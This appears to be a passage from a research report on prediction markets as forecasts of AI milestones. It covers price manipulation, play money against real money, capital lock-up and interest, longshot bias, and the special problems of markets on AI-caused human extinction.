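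The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. Manifold then suspended trading on most of the Sweepcash markets and closed the scheme, which ended the experiment. Prices had recovered 42% of the way in six days, compared with 25% in a week for mana, but the sample was small and the Sweepcash markets were busier. Among markets where somebody had traded in the previous day, prices recovered 51% of the way with mana and 43% with Sweepcash, so switching to dollars made no clear difference.

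This test used real money, but in small amounts. The average Sweepcash market had 14 traders and $176 of volume when the researchers made their bet, so a trader who corrected the price still stood to gain very little. The test is weak evidence about markets with millions of dollars in them. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size might last longer there, because undoing it would take more money and other traders would be more inclined to think that whoever spent so much knew something. Nobody has run that experiment, which would be very expensive.

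They also think their results understate how easily prices can be manipulated. They made only one trade per market, and all the trades in the main experiment moved the price by exactly five points, which might have looked suspicious. A real manipulator could trade again whenever the price began to recover. A much larger price change might work less well, though, if nobody found the resulting price believable.

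### Play money against real money

Economists have often argued that markets forecast well because traders stand to lose their own money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues tested this in *Prediction Markets* (2004), using 208 American football games from autumn 2003. They compared prices on TradeSports, a real-money exchange, with prices on NewsFutures, where traders used play money and the richest could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For each game, they used the last price before noon on game day.

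Favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1% and won 65.9% of the time, while those on NewsFutures had an average price of 65.6% and won 66.8% of the time. The markets' errors, measured by the average price of the losing team, were nearly equal, at 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures. A trader could also have profited in either market by using the other's prices as a guide, which suggests that an average of the two would have been a better forecast than either.

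Servan-Schreiber and colleagues propose two opposing effects, which may have cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to do research. But traders in a real-money market may be rich because they inherited money or are good at something else, whereas on NewsFutures the only way to get rich was to predict well, so the traders with the most influence were those with the best records.

Football is an easy test for play money, however. The teams are evenly matched, the relevant information is in the newspapers, and about 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures. Even the average of nearly 2,000 contestants in a free online competition had an error of only 0.443. The forecasts were all so close that money had little room to make a difference. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly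 more accurate for events outside sport. This result is probably more relevant to AI milestones, though neither study covered questions with horizons of decades.

Later comparisons have not settled the matter. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Hypermind, a play-money market with $5,000 a year in prizes, was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than the British exchange Betfair on four political events. These were the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election in 2016, and Emmanuel Macron's election in 2017. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, and four events are a very small sample. All four were also hard to predict, so a market with less confident prices or a different political slant could have scored better even if its traders knew no more than those elsewhere.

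*Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections. The study counted a market as accurate if it predicted the outcome better than chance. By this measure, 93% of the markets on PredictIt were accurate, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most money. But the platforms offered different questions. Rasooly and Rozzi note that in August 2024 PredictIt had 10 markets open and Polymarket had 504. A few well-known contests may be easier to predict. When Crane and Strumpf scored Polymarket and Kalshi on the same state races for president, Polymarket came out slightly ahead. The platforms' accuracy ranking seems to depend on the questions as much as on the money.

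Mana has some value to the people who trade it. By May 2024, they had donated $316,000 worth of it to charity. Many Manifold users are interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, and may value a dollar for charity about as highly as a dollar for themselves.

On 23 April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut the donation value of mana by a factor of ten, and gave users a week, later extended to 15 May, to donate at the old rate. Rasooly and Rozzi looked at gifts to a fund run by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that received the most from Manifold users. In the week after the announcement, the number of donations rose more than a hundredfold and their total value more than two hundredfold. (By September 2025, the rate was back at 100 mana to the dollar.)

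The surge in donations shows that users noticed their mana was about to lose 90% of its value, but not that they had been trading carefully in order to give more. Even someone who played for fun and never thought about charity had a reason to donate that week, before the drop.

Reputation is the other motive. Manifold ranks users by monthly profits and shows them charts of their accuracy. One of its most successful traders said doing well there was "somewhat of a badge of honour", and also mentioned charity. This may explain why about 10,000 people were active on the site in late 2023. But someone who wants to climb the rankings will look for larger profits than the 5 mana she could earn by correcting a small error on an obscure AI question.

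Manifold also sells mana for dollars. This weakens the argument that play money gives influence to people who predict well, since a newcomer can buy 5,000 mana for $50 and have more to bet than many traders who earned theirs. On a question with a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, betting all 5,000 mana on YES would move the price from 50% to 97%.

### Moving a price that newspapers quote

Prices on Polymarket usually cost much more to move. Tsang and Yang estimated how the price of a Trump victory in 2024 responded to each million dollars of net buying. They worked with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a five-cent change means more for a share that costs 10 cents than for one that costs 50. If net purchases of Q million dollars raise the log-odds by λ × Q, the price rises by about

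p(1 − p) × λ × Q

When the market was at its thinnest, λ was 0.518, and a net purchase of $1 million at a price of 50% would have moved the price by about 13 points. By October λ was about 0.01, and the same purchase would have moved the price by a quarter of a point. If the relation stays linear, moving the price five points would have taken a net purchase of about $390,000 in the thin period and $20 million in October.

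Few markets are anywhere near that large. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, made similar estimates for 11,898 kinds of share traded in 2024 and 2025. They detected an effect of buying on the price for 43% of them. Among these, the median amount that accompanied a five-point move was $21,773 overall, $110,183 in sport and $8,144 in technology. For comparison, all the trading on Polymarket's question about OpenAI announcing AGI came to $68,632 by mid-May 2026.

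A manipulator might pay such sums if journalists then reported the new price as a fact. Polymarket has an agreement with Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and Kalshi has agreements with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore searched 6,990 news articles for sentences that quoted odds. They found 1,582 and traced 918 of them to a particular market. They also identified 44,976 dislocations, which they define as price moves of at least five points with unusually heavy one-sided trading.

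In the three days after a dislocation, articles quoted a market's odds about a third more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. The increase was consistent in politics, sport, finance and cryptocurrency. In technology, articles quoted the odds more often after dislocations in 2024 but less often in 2025, so there is no good evidence of an increase there. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that technology reporters cover product announcements directly and have less use for the odds. They also stress that the association does not show that price moves cause coverage, since a debate or a court ruling can lead people to trade and journalists to write at the same time.

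A market's prominence, measured by its earlier trading volume, was a much better predictor of whether journalists would cite it than the size of the price move. This works against anyone who hopes to move a price cheaply and get it into the news. For the least prominent fifth of dislocations, about $5,200 of trading accompanied a five-point move, but journalists cited only 0.55% of them within a week. For the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.93%. Dividing the trading amount by the citation rate gives $933,000 per citation for the first group and $822,000 for the second, with the other groups between about $0.7 million and $1 million. For technology markets as a whole, the figure is $1.2 million.

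Ibrahim and Zaki call this ratio epistemic leverage. They did not observe anyone trying to buy coverage, and a price move engineered without news might attract less attention than the average one, so the ratio is not a price at which anyone could buy coverage. It also overstates the real expense, because a trader who spends $57,000 on shares still owns them and can sell them later. Similarly, on the Manifold question at the start of this section, the first trader pays 106 mana but can expect to lose only 5.

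These figures cover only news articles. Bloggers and forum users also quote prices on AGI, often from Manifold, where moving a price by five points can cost a dollar, and they may be less careful than newspapers to choose prominent markets. The data also end before Polymarket's January 2026 agreement with Dow Jones. If publishers build the odds into their own pages and tools, readers can see a price without a journalist having decided that the market was worth citing.

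## Distant dates and locked-up money

Someone who is sure a price is wrong may still not bet against it if the question won't resolve for years. For example, a trader might think AI has a 5% chance of reaching some milestone within nine years. The exchange pays no interest on bets, while she could earn 4% a year in a savings account.

A dollar in the account grows to 1.04^9, or $1.42, by the time the question resolves, so a dollar that arrives in nine years is worth about 70 cents to her today. A YES share has a 5% chance of paying that dollar and a NO share has a 95% chance, so she values them at 3.5 cents and 66.7 cents. She will buy YES if the price is below 3.5%, and NO if the price is above 33.3%, where a NO share costs less than 66.7 cents. Between those prices, she does better to leave her money in the account.

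### The no-trade band

The prices at which a trader gains nothing by buying either side form her no-trade band. If she believes the probability is q, and a dollar would grow to b dollars elsewhere by the time the question resolves, the band runs from

q / b to 1 − (1 − q) / b

The band is 1 − 1/b wide whatever she believes. If she thinks the event unlikely, nearly all of the band lies above her belief, because NO shares are expensive and the interest she gives up by waiting is proportional to the money she puts in. The table shows the band for a belief of 5% and savings at 4%.

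| Horizon | She buys YES below | She buys NO above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 2 years | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| 5 years | 4.1% | 21.9% |
| 9 years | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| 14 years | 2.9% | 45.1% |

A nine-year question could therefore stand at 30% even if everyone who looked at it thought the chance was 5%. Even a trader who is sure the milestone won't happen values a NO share at only 70.3 cents, so she stops buying NO once the YES price has fallen to 29.7%. If prices on distant questions fall lower, some traders must be accepting a smaller return, planning to sell early or trading for reasons other than profit.

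Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, express the same result as a range of beliefs. At a price p, people don't trade if their belief lies between 1 − (1 − p)b and pb, where b is what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the market resolves. Manifold's 2028 question stood at 15% with nearly twenty months to run, so people who could earn 4% a year elsewhere and put the chance between 9% and 16% had no reason to bet.

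Traders can't earn 4% on mana in a bank, but they can bet it on other questions, where a good trader may earn much more. Page and Clemen point out that someone who expects to gain 2% per bet needs only five bets in a row to make a little over 10%. A trader who could make 10% a year this way would buy NO at 15% only if she put the chance of AGI below about 0.5%. A sceptic who put it at 5% would bet against AGI if she could otherwise earn 4% a year, but not if she could earn 10%. The traders with the best records therefore have the most reason to avoid distant questions.

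All this assumes that traders hold their shares until the question resolves. In practice they can sell earlier, and Page and Clemen call their model simplistic for leaving this out. A trader who expects the price to fall from 30% to 20% within a year can buy NO at 70 cents and sell at 80. But someone has to buy from her, and that buyer still has eight years to wait until the question resolves.

### When YES can pay early

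A deadline question resolves YES as soon as the milestone is reached, while NO holders have to wait for the deadline. The 3.5-cent figure above is based on both sides waiting the full nine years, so it understates what YES is worth.

If the trader thinks the milestone is equally likely to come at any time in the nine years, a YES share is worth 4.2 cents to her. If she thinks it will come within two years or not at all, the share is worth 4.8 cents. NO is worth 66.7 cents in every case. Because early payment makes YES more attractive without changing the value of NO, it tends to raise the price.

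The effect is larger for a milestone that she considers likely. If she puts the probability at 90%, a YES share that pays only at the deadline is worth 63 cents to her. The share is worth 76 cents if the milestone is equally likely to come at any time, and 87 cents if it will come within two years or not at all. A dispute over whether a system counts as AGI would delay payment and reduce these values.

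### Two explanations of the drift towards 50%

A wide no-trade band reduces trading but doesn't by itself push the price up or down. Page and Clemen explain why the price should move towards 50%. Suppose it is 80%, and a dollar invested elsewhere would grow by 10% before the question resolves. Only people who put the probability above 88% will then buy YES, and only people who put it below 78% will buy NO. The delay deters YES buyers whose estimates are between 80% and 88%, but only those NO buyers whose estimates are between 78% and 80%. With fewer buyers of YES, the price falls. Below 50%, the effect is reversed and the price rises. Page and Clemen prove this for small discounts and for many distributions of belief, including most with a single peak.

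The size of the effect depends on how much people disagree. Suppose risk-neutral traders have equal budgets, and their probability estimates are most common at 0% and become steadily rarer up to 100%, averaging 33%. If the question resolves at once, everybody trades and the price is 38%. If traders must wait nine years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the price rises only two points, to 40%, but 54% of them drop out.

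If traders nearly agree, the price can move much further. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) calculated a case in which the true chance is 5%, the average belief is 5.4% and the question resolves in two years. Traders can instead put their money in savings at 4% a year or in stocks with an expected return of 10%. The predicted price is 11.5%. Almost everyone in this market would like to bet on NO, but at a price near 5%, a winning NO share returns too little to be worth a two-year wait.

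Maresca's calculation extends a model from Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), which starts from the money each side has to commit. A buyer who pays 18 cents for a YES share worth 20 expects an 11% return, while a buyer who pays 78 cents for a NO share worth 80 expects less than 3%. If other investments would return 8% over the same period, traders have reason to correct the first mispricing but not the second, so cheap shares tend to be overpriced. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a post by a developer at the play-money site PlayMoney, gives an extreme case in which the price is 2% and holding NO takes about 50 times as much capital as holding the same number of YES shares.

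Page and Clemen write about impatience and Antweiler about forgone investments, but their formulas imply the same no-trade band. In Page and Clemen's main model, a trader bets everything as soon as the price leaves her band, while in Antweiler's she bets more as the price moves further from it.

### Prices on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets from Intrade, a real-money exchange. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and covered sport, politics and other events such as the Academy Awards. Nearly all ran for at least a month, and the longest for 649 days. Because many markets depended on the same event, such as an election, Page and Clemen grouped them into 597 competitions and gave each competition the same weight.

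Contracts priced at 20% paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80% paid out 87.4% of the time. The errors were about twice as large in politics, where contracts at those prices paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. Economists call this pattern, in which likely events are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive, the favourite–longshot bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes it as a form of underconfidence.

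The bias was stronger in prices more than 100 days before the end, and it also grew with the number of days remaining in a statistical model that used the exact count. This fits the argument about waiting, but it also fits a simpler explanation, which Page and Clemen mention, that people know less about distant events.

The model predicts large distortions, or no trade at all, at prices very close to 0% and 100%, but Intrade's customers traded at such prices more than a year ahead, and the prices were roughly right. Page and Clemen suggest that people who still trade at these prices may be unusually patient, enjoy gambling or want to influence what others think of the odds. Any of these groups could be setting the price of an unlikely AI milestone, and a price set by people trying to influence opinion may be less accurate than Intrade's were.

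A patient trader could have made money from the bias. Page and Clemen tested a rule of buying anything above 50% and selling anything below it on the later half of their markets, and the average return was 9.55%. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing, so Page and Clemen do not claim that Intrade's customers missed an easy profit.

Intrade paid interest, but only on balances above $20,000, and the bias still appeared. Interest at a bank's rate would not compensate skilled traders or keen gamblers for the bets and games they missed while their money was locked up.

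### Discounts in near-certain prices

For most of 2025, Polymarket had a question on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. NO shares traded at about 96 cents for months. Buying NO at that price would have earned only about 4.2%, with the money tied up for most of the year. Traders could therefore have been nearly certain that he wouldn't return, even though the price implied a 4% chance that he would.

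Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use such cases to measure the settlement discount, the part of a price's shortfall that comes from the wait and not from doubt. Their model is

price = probability × D

where D is the present value of a certain dollar at settlement. It is 1 if settlement is immediate and falls as the wait grows. If the probability is close to 1, the price is close to D.

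To estimate D, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts with one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, and used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement as their estimate. Buyers at those prices would have earned an average of 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on how close to the top of the price range the cutoff was set.

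Gebele and Matthes then checked how much of the error in long-dated prices this explained. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between the average payout and the price grew by about 1.7 points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Dividing each price by D reduced this growth by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the line. When they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to others, the reduction was between 56% and 93%.

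The 88% figure comes from the line that implies a return of 6.9% a year, and it probably attributes some real doubt about the outcome to the wait. If traders saw a small chance of a surprise, and a larger one on more distant questions, the method would count that doubt as part of the discount for waiting, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge. They also excluded markets with sharp reversals. This may matter because it removes some of the cases in which a near-certain contract turned out to be a bad bet, and distant questions have more time to reverse. The 60% figure implies a return of 4.4%, which is closer to what savers could get.

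Correcting for the discount made the prices better calibrated but hardly more accurate. For questions more than 180 days from settlement, calibration error fell by 20%, while the Brier score, which also reflects how uncertain the events are, improved by only 0.6%.

The formula also can't apply to both sides of a question at once. The two prices add up to about $1, so a discount on the NO share means a premium on the YES share. Dividing the 15-cent YES price for AGI before 2028 by D gives a 16% chance that it arrives in time. Dividing the 85-cent NO price by D gives a 91% chance that it doesn't, which leaves a 9% chance that it does. People whose estimates fall between 9% and 16% are in the no-trade band and have no reason to buy either share at that price. The wait therefore makes the price less precise, and the formula can't recover a single probability from it.

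Some markets on Polymarket avoid much of the discount by giving traders part of their money back early. Suppose exactly one of three companies, A, B and C, can win a market on the best AI model. A trader who holds NO on A and NO on B will receive $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. Those two shares pay the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share in C, and in markets set up for it, Polymarket lets her swap one for the other immediately. The discount on each NO share shrinks as the number of answers grows. If a guaranteed dollar at settlement is worth 96 cents now, a near-certain NO share should trade at about 98 cents with three possible answers and 99.4 cents with eight. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in these markets did stay closer to $1, and closer still when there were more answers.

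This works for a question about which year AGI will arrive, if the answers include every year and "never", but not for separate deadlines such as "before 2028" and "before 2030", because both can resolve YES.

### A taste for long shots

Traders can also overprice unlikely outcomes because they like cheap bets with large payouts or overestimate small probabilities. This overpricing would occur even if winners collected immediately.

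Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025, both at the close and, where possible, daily for up to ten days before it. On average, people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

The delay before payout cannot explain these losses, because at 4% a year, waiting ten days takes only about a tenth of a cent off the value of a dollar. Bürgi and colleagues found the bias on each of the ten days as well as at the close, and in markets of every size. They explain it by modest disagreement among traders combined with a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. Even a slight overestimate can cause a large percentage loss when the price is low. For example, a contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time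 loses 40% on average.

People who accepted posted offers lost an average of 31% per contract after fees, and those who posted the offers lost 10%. These averages give a one-cent contract the same weight as a 99-cent one, so they exaggerate how much money people lost in total. The bias appears to have weakened in 2025. Many of the markets were also unlike AI questions. The most common kind was open for just 24 hours and covered subjects such as the next day's high temperature in a city.

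If the bias comes from waiting for the payout, it should disappear as the date approaches, and paying interest should reduce it. If it comes from a taste for long shots, it should last until the end. The Kalshi results show that the second kind of bias exists. Intrade's prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end and less so further out, as the first explanation predicts. On a distant question the two probably reinforce each other, because enthusiasts buy YES at 5 cents and the people who could correct them would have to lock up 95 cents to bet against each share.

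Both effects push the price above the probability for unlikely AI milestones with distant deadlines and below it for likely ones. The chance of early payment counteracts the effect on likely milestones. Neither body of data gives a correction suitable for a question resolving in 2035 or 2040.

### Paying interest

An exchange can pay interest on money that would otherwise earn nothing while held in a bet. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year, and Polymarket paid 4% but only on selected long-running markets.

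In April, Kalshi's price for an AGI announcement before 2030 was 44%. If traders earned no interest on their positions and could earn 4% elsewhere, those who put the probability between 35% and 51% would have had no reason to trade. Interest at 3.25% would narrow that range to about 42% to 45%, if the price stayed the same and all payouts came at the deadline.

Interest helps less if the trader would otherwise buy stocks. If stocks are expected to return 10% a year, the no-trade band on a nine-year question is 58 points wide without interest and still more than 40 points wide with 4% interest. Antweiler therefore proposed that the market's operator invest each trader's cash in a diversified portfolio suited to that trader's risk tolerance.

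Exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, not its purchase price. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, so she earns interest on $250 instead of the $500 she put in. A trader who is eventually proved right therefore earns less interest if the price falls in the meantime.

Gebele and Matthes warn of a possible side effect of paying interest on only some markets. On Polymarket, a trader could buy both YES and NO in a qualifying market and collect 4% with very little risk. She might then want a return of more than 4% before putting money into any other market, which would increase the discount there. They see no clear sign of this yet. They did find that prices for near-certain outcomes stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if interest reduces the discount, but the exchanges differ in many other ways.

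There isn't yet enough data from real markets to tell whether paying interest makes long-range prices more accurate. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, the exchanges had not been paying interest long enough for any market lasting more than about a year and a half to open and resolve. He instead ran a simulation in which copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 acted as the traders.

Each of the 400 simulated markets had ten traders with $10,000 each. Maresca told half the traders that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other half that they had a medium one. The true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws at that probability, which gave them a good but imperfect estimate of it. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in savings or a riskier asset. The event would resolve in four days in some markets and in two years in others. Over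 two years, savings would return 8% and the riskier asset an expected 20%. Half the markets of each kind paid interest at the savings rate.

| | Average error of the final price (points) | Share of wealth in the market at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 | 17% |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 | 74% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 | 62% |

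The longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 points without interest and 0.12 points with it, a reduction of about 83%. The theory had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated how much long waits distort prices, and that interest matters mainly because it brings people into the market.

The finding about participation is better supported than the one about accuracy. Traders in the two-year markets without interest kept most of their money out, and the difference was far too large to be chance. The increase in the final error was statistically significant when Maresca used the last trade as the price, but not when the price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell.

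His comparison with Intrade is also weaker than it looks. He cites biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points from Page and Clemen, but 10.9% is the share of political contracts priced at 20% that paid out, not a bias. Their figures are also for prices of 20% and 80%, while he simulated probabilities of 5% and 95%. Intrade's prices were close to correct near the ends of the scale.

The traders in the simulation read that their money would be unavailable for two years, but they didn't actually wait that long. They couldn't sell early or use the money on other questions. After early trials, Maresca also removed traders with a low tolerance for risk because they hardly ever took part. Every trader had good evidence about a fixed probability, which nobody has about AGI. The result suggests that a long wait does little harm to prices when traders are well informed and roughly agree.

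Interest could make prices harder to manipulate, even if it hardly improves the average price. Maresca notes that more money in the market should make it harder to move the price and keep it there.

### Loans and chains of shorter markets

A site can also free up locked-up money by lending traders their own stakes. Manifold has at times given users interest-free loans of part of the mana in their open bets. Users can bet the loan on other questions before repaying it.

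Suppose the trader from the start of this section could borrow half of her stake and repay it after nine years. She would buy YES below 4.1% and NO above 21.6%, compared with 3.5% and 33.3% without the loan. If she could borrow the whole stake, the band between the two prices would disappear. But a trader who loses borrowed mana may be unable to repay it, so the site takes on part of her risk. If the site ties the loan to the current value of her shares, she can also borrow less when the price moves against her, a drawback the PlayMoney developer points out.

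A site could also divide the wait into shorter ones. Alongside a market on whether a milestone will arrive within nine years, it could open another that pays out in one year according to the long-term market's price on that day. If that price was 20%, a YES share would pay 20 cents and a NO share 80. Another market would do the same each year until the deadline.

Each market in this chain would tie up money for only a year. A trader who expected next year's price to be 5% would buy YES below 4.8% and NO above 8.7%, so the price would stay much closer to her expectation than on a nine-year question.

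But the small gaps can add up. If each year's price is at the top of the band around the next year's price, the first price in a chain of nine can be 33.3% even when everyone puts the final probability at 5%. The chain improves the price only if traders expect next year's price to be about right, because if they expect it to be too high, they will pay too much this year as well.

A trader in an ordinary long-dated market can already do something similar by buying now and selling in a year. The chain's advantage is that it guarantees a payment on a known date, so the trader doesn't need to find a buyer. But it also gives people a reason to push next year's price on the day that price sets the payment, which may cost very little in a thin market.

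The PlayMoney developer compares long-term markets to "stonks", Manifold questions that never resolve, on which traders can profit only by guessing what other traders will do. A chain ends with a real outcome, but most people who trade in its early years would be paid long before anyone knows that outcome.

The PlayMoney post proposes dropping locked stakes for long-term questions. Users would forecast without tying up any currency, and the site would give more weight to people who had done well before, much as Metaculus does. This depends on skill at short-term questions carrying over to long-term ones. The developer assumes it does, but for AGI there is no record of resolved long-term questions that could confirm this.

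## Takeover questions, where a winning bet cannot be collected

Waiting for a payout reduces what a winning share is worth, but a winning YES share on human extinction is worth nothing however short the wait, because nobody would be left to collect. Such bets predate online prediction markets. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that in 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

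### What each side stands to gain

Suppose a trader buys YES shares in a question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, and holds them to the end. If humanity survives, the shares pay nothing. If AI kills everyone, YES wins, but the trader is dead. If she puts the probability of extinction at q, a YES share is worth

q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0

to her. Someone who is 99% sure of extinction has no more reason to buy and hold YES than someone who thinks it impossible.

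A NO share pays 1 if humanity survives. Its value to a trader depends on what she would otherwise do with the money. If she would spend it today, buying the share means giving up something she could have enjoyed, so the share is worth 1 − q to her, less a discount for the wait, where q is her probability of extinction. If she would save it, q makes no difference, because extinction would make her savings as useless as her shares, and she only has to compare what the two would pay if humanity survives. An optimist and a pessimist who both want to save would therefore both buy NO whenever it pays better than a savings account.

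*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a general formula. If extinction cancels all bets, a trader should pay for a YES share in any event E only what the event's probability would be if she knew humanity would survive. By Bayes' theorem, this is

P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

where X is extinction before the market pays out. If E is extinction itself, the result is zero.

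The formula also applies to milestone questions. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone before the market pays out. If there is no other threat, the overall chance of extinction is 10%, and a YES share in AGI before 2030 is worth 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or 44 cents. The price would be about six points too low, a worry that AI Impacts has raised about such questions. The effect disappears if the exchange pays as soon as AGI arrives and traders have time to spend their winnings.

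The distortion is small over short periods. In one of the post's examples, the chance of extinction within the year is 3%, but only 0.2% if China invades Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A YES share on an invasion would then be worth 9.27 cents instead of 9.

### Why the prices are not zero

The post suggests that this problem is largely why neither Polymarket nor Kalshi has a question on human extinction. Manifold has many such questions. In 2023, the probability on one of them that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 was 30%, according to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*.

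Traders may buy YES without expecting extinction, because they hope to sell at a higher price after alarming news makes other traders more worried. But each buyer depends on a later one, and the last is left with worthless shares. If all the traders thought this through and cared only about profit, nobody would buy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote a Manifold question that relies on this kind of trading. The question cancels before its deadline and returns everyone's mana, so traders can benefit only from what they do with their paper gains in the meantime.

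Waiting also deters people from betting on NO. At a price of 30% in autumn 2023, a NO share held until 2030 would have returned a little under 6% a year. A good trader might make more than that on other Manifold questions, so the wait could explain why good traders stayed away. It could not explain why cautious savers did, because a savings account at 4% would have returned less.

Other people buy YES to state an opinion. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of Manifold questions about AI catastrophes, called many of them "mana-weighted polls" because traders can't benefit when their YES shares win. Mana is cheap, so people can register a belief this way for little money, but correcting a price that someone has pushed up costs much more.

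### Noise or a rough poll

Some of these prices contradict one another. Manifold has a question on whether humanity will go extinct from any cause before 2030, which resolves NO if anyone is alive on 1 January 2030. It was once priced below a question on extinction by AI alone, although AI is one of the possible causes. A commenter blamed the incentives and the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it.

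On ordinary questions, a trader could profit from such a contradiction by buying YES on the lower-priced question and NO on the higher-priced one. On takeover questions, she couldn't collect on the YES shares, so she would do better to buy only NO. Traders would therefore have a reason to push down a price that was too high, but not to raise one that was too low.

Other prices reflect hardly any trading. In May 2026, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, but only nine people had traded. Five answers stood at exactly 20% and four at exactly 28%, which suggests that few people had bet on them. Nobody could ever collect on a bet here, because the question has an answer only if humanity is wiped out.

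A question with hundreds of traders is better evidence of what Manifold's users think than one with only a few. But its price still reflects only the people who chose to trade, with more weight for those who spend more mana. The chance of profit draws people to NO and lowers the price, while the long wait and the wish to make a statement keep it higher. Nobody has measured these effects on extinction questions, so a reader can't infer the traders' average belief from a price of 30%.

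Changes in the price may be more informative than its level. If the price jumps on the day a laboratory announces a new model, while the wait and the incentives stay the same, some traders have probably become more worried or expect others to become so.

Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money because its users don't bet. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained that Metaculus encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on extinction questions. But its scoring can't reward them for this. In every future where people survive to calculate the scores, a forecaster who enters 0.1% will score better than one who enters 20%.

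### Disasters that leave survivors

The argument weakens if winners might live to spend their money. Let s be the chance that, if the disaster happens, the trader survives and the market pays her in money she can still use. If she would otherwise save, and ignoring interest, she should pay up to

qs / (qs + 1 − q)

for a YES share. If she puts the probability of the disaster at 10%, the share is worth the full 10 cents when s is 1, 5.3 cents when s is one half, and 1.1 cents when s is one tenth. A plague that kills half of humanity is the middle case.

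A bettor who survives also needs the payout currency to keep its value. An Australian reader of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* had considered betting on nuclear war. He thought his own government was more likely than most to keep functioning afterwards, but the markets would have paid him in US dollars.

If an AI seized control but left people, banks and exchanges in place, YES holders could collect as they would on an election, provided somebody was still free to declare that the takeover had happened. Winners might even be able to collect on an extinction question. Manifold's question on extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans. A commenter pointed out that it would therefore resolve YES if everyone had become an upload, a mind running on a computer, and that the uploads could collect their mana.

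In March 2025, Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had seven traders and a price of 5%. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, argued that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone. In his view, the price mostly reflects the narrower possibility that AI kills half a billion people and leaves Manifold working. Someone who expects AI disasters to be large but survivable would read the 5% as a fairly direct estimate of the chance that AI kills that many people.

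### Smaller disasters and conditional markets

Prices on smaller disasters are easier to interpret, and some people hope to extrapolate from them. In wars and epidemics, the chance that deaths exceed a given number often falls by a roughly constant factor each time that number grows tenfold. Suppose markets gave a 40% chance of an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of one with at least a million. The chance would fall by 37% for each tenfold increase, and extending the curve to 8 billion deaths would give about 1.6%.

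This extrapolation works only if extinction lies on the same curve as smaller disasters. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI capable of killing a large part of humanity would probably kill all of it, the curve has a second hump at the end, and markets on smaller disasters provide no information about its height. A decade without AI disasters would then be little reassurance about extinction. Another trader asked him on the same page why AI should go from killing nobody to killing everybody, and anyone using the extrapolation would have to settle that disagreement first.

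One can also multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction. A commenter on Manifold's question about extinction before 2030 did this with Metaculus forecasts:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Weak AGI by the start of 2027 | 50% |
| Superintelligence within three years of weak AGI | 48% |
| A bad transition to a world with superintelligence | 50% |
| At least 95% of people die, if an AI catastrophe kills at least 10% | 75% |
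| Humanity goes extinct, if the population falls by 95% | 40% |

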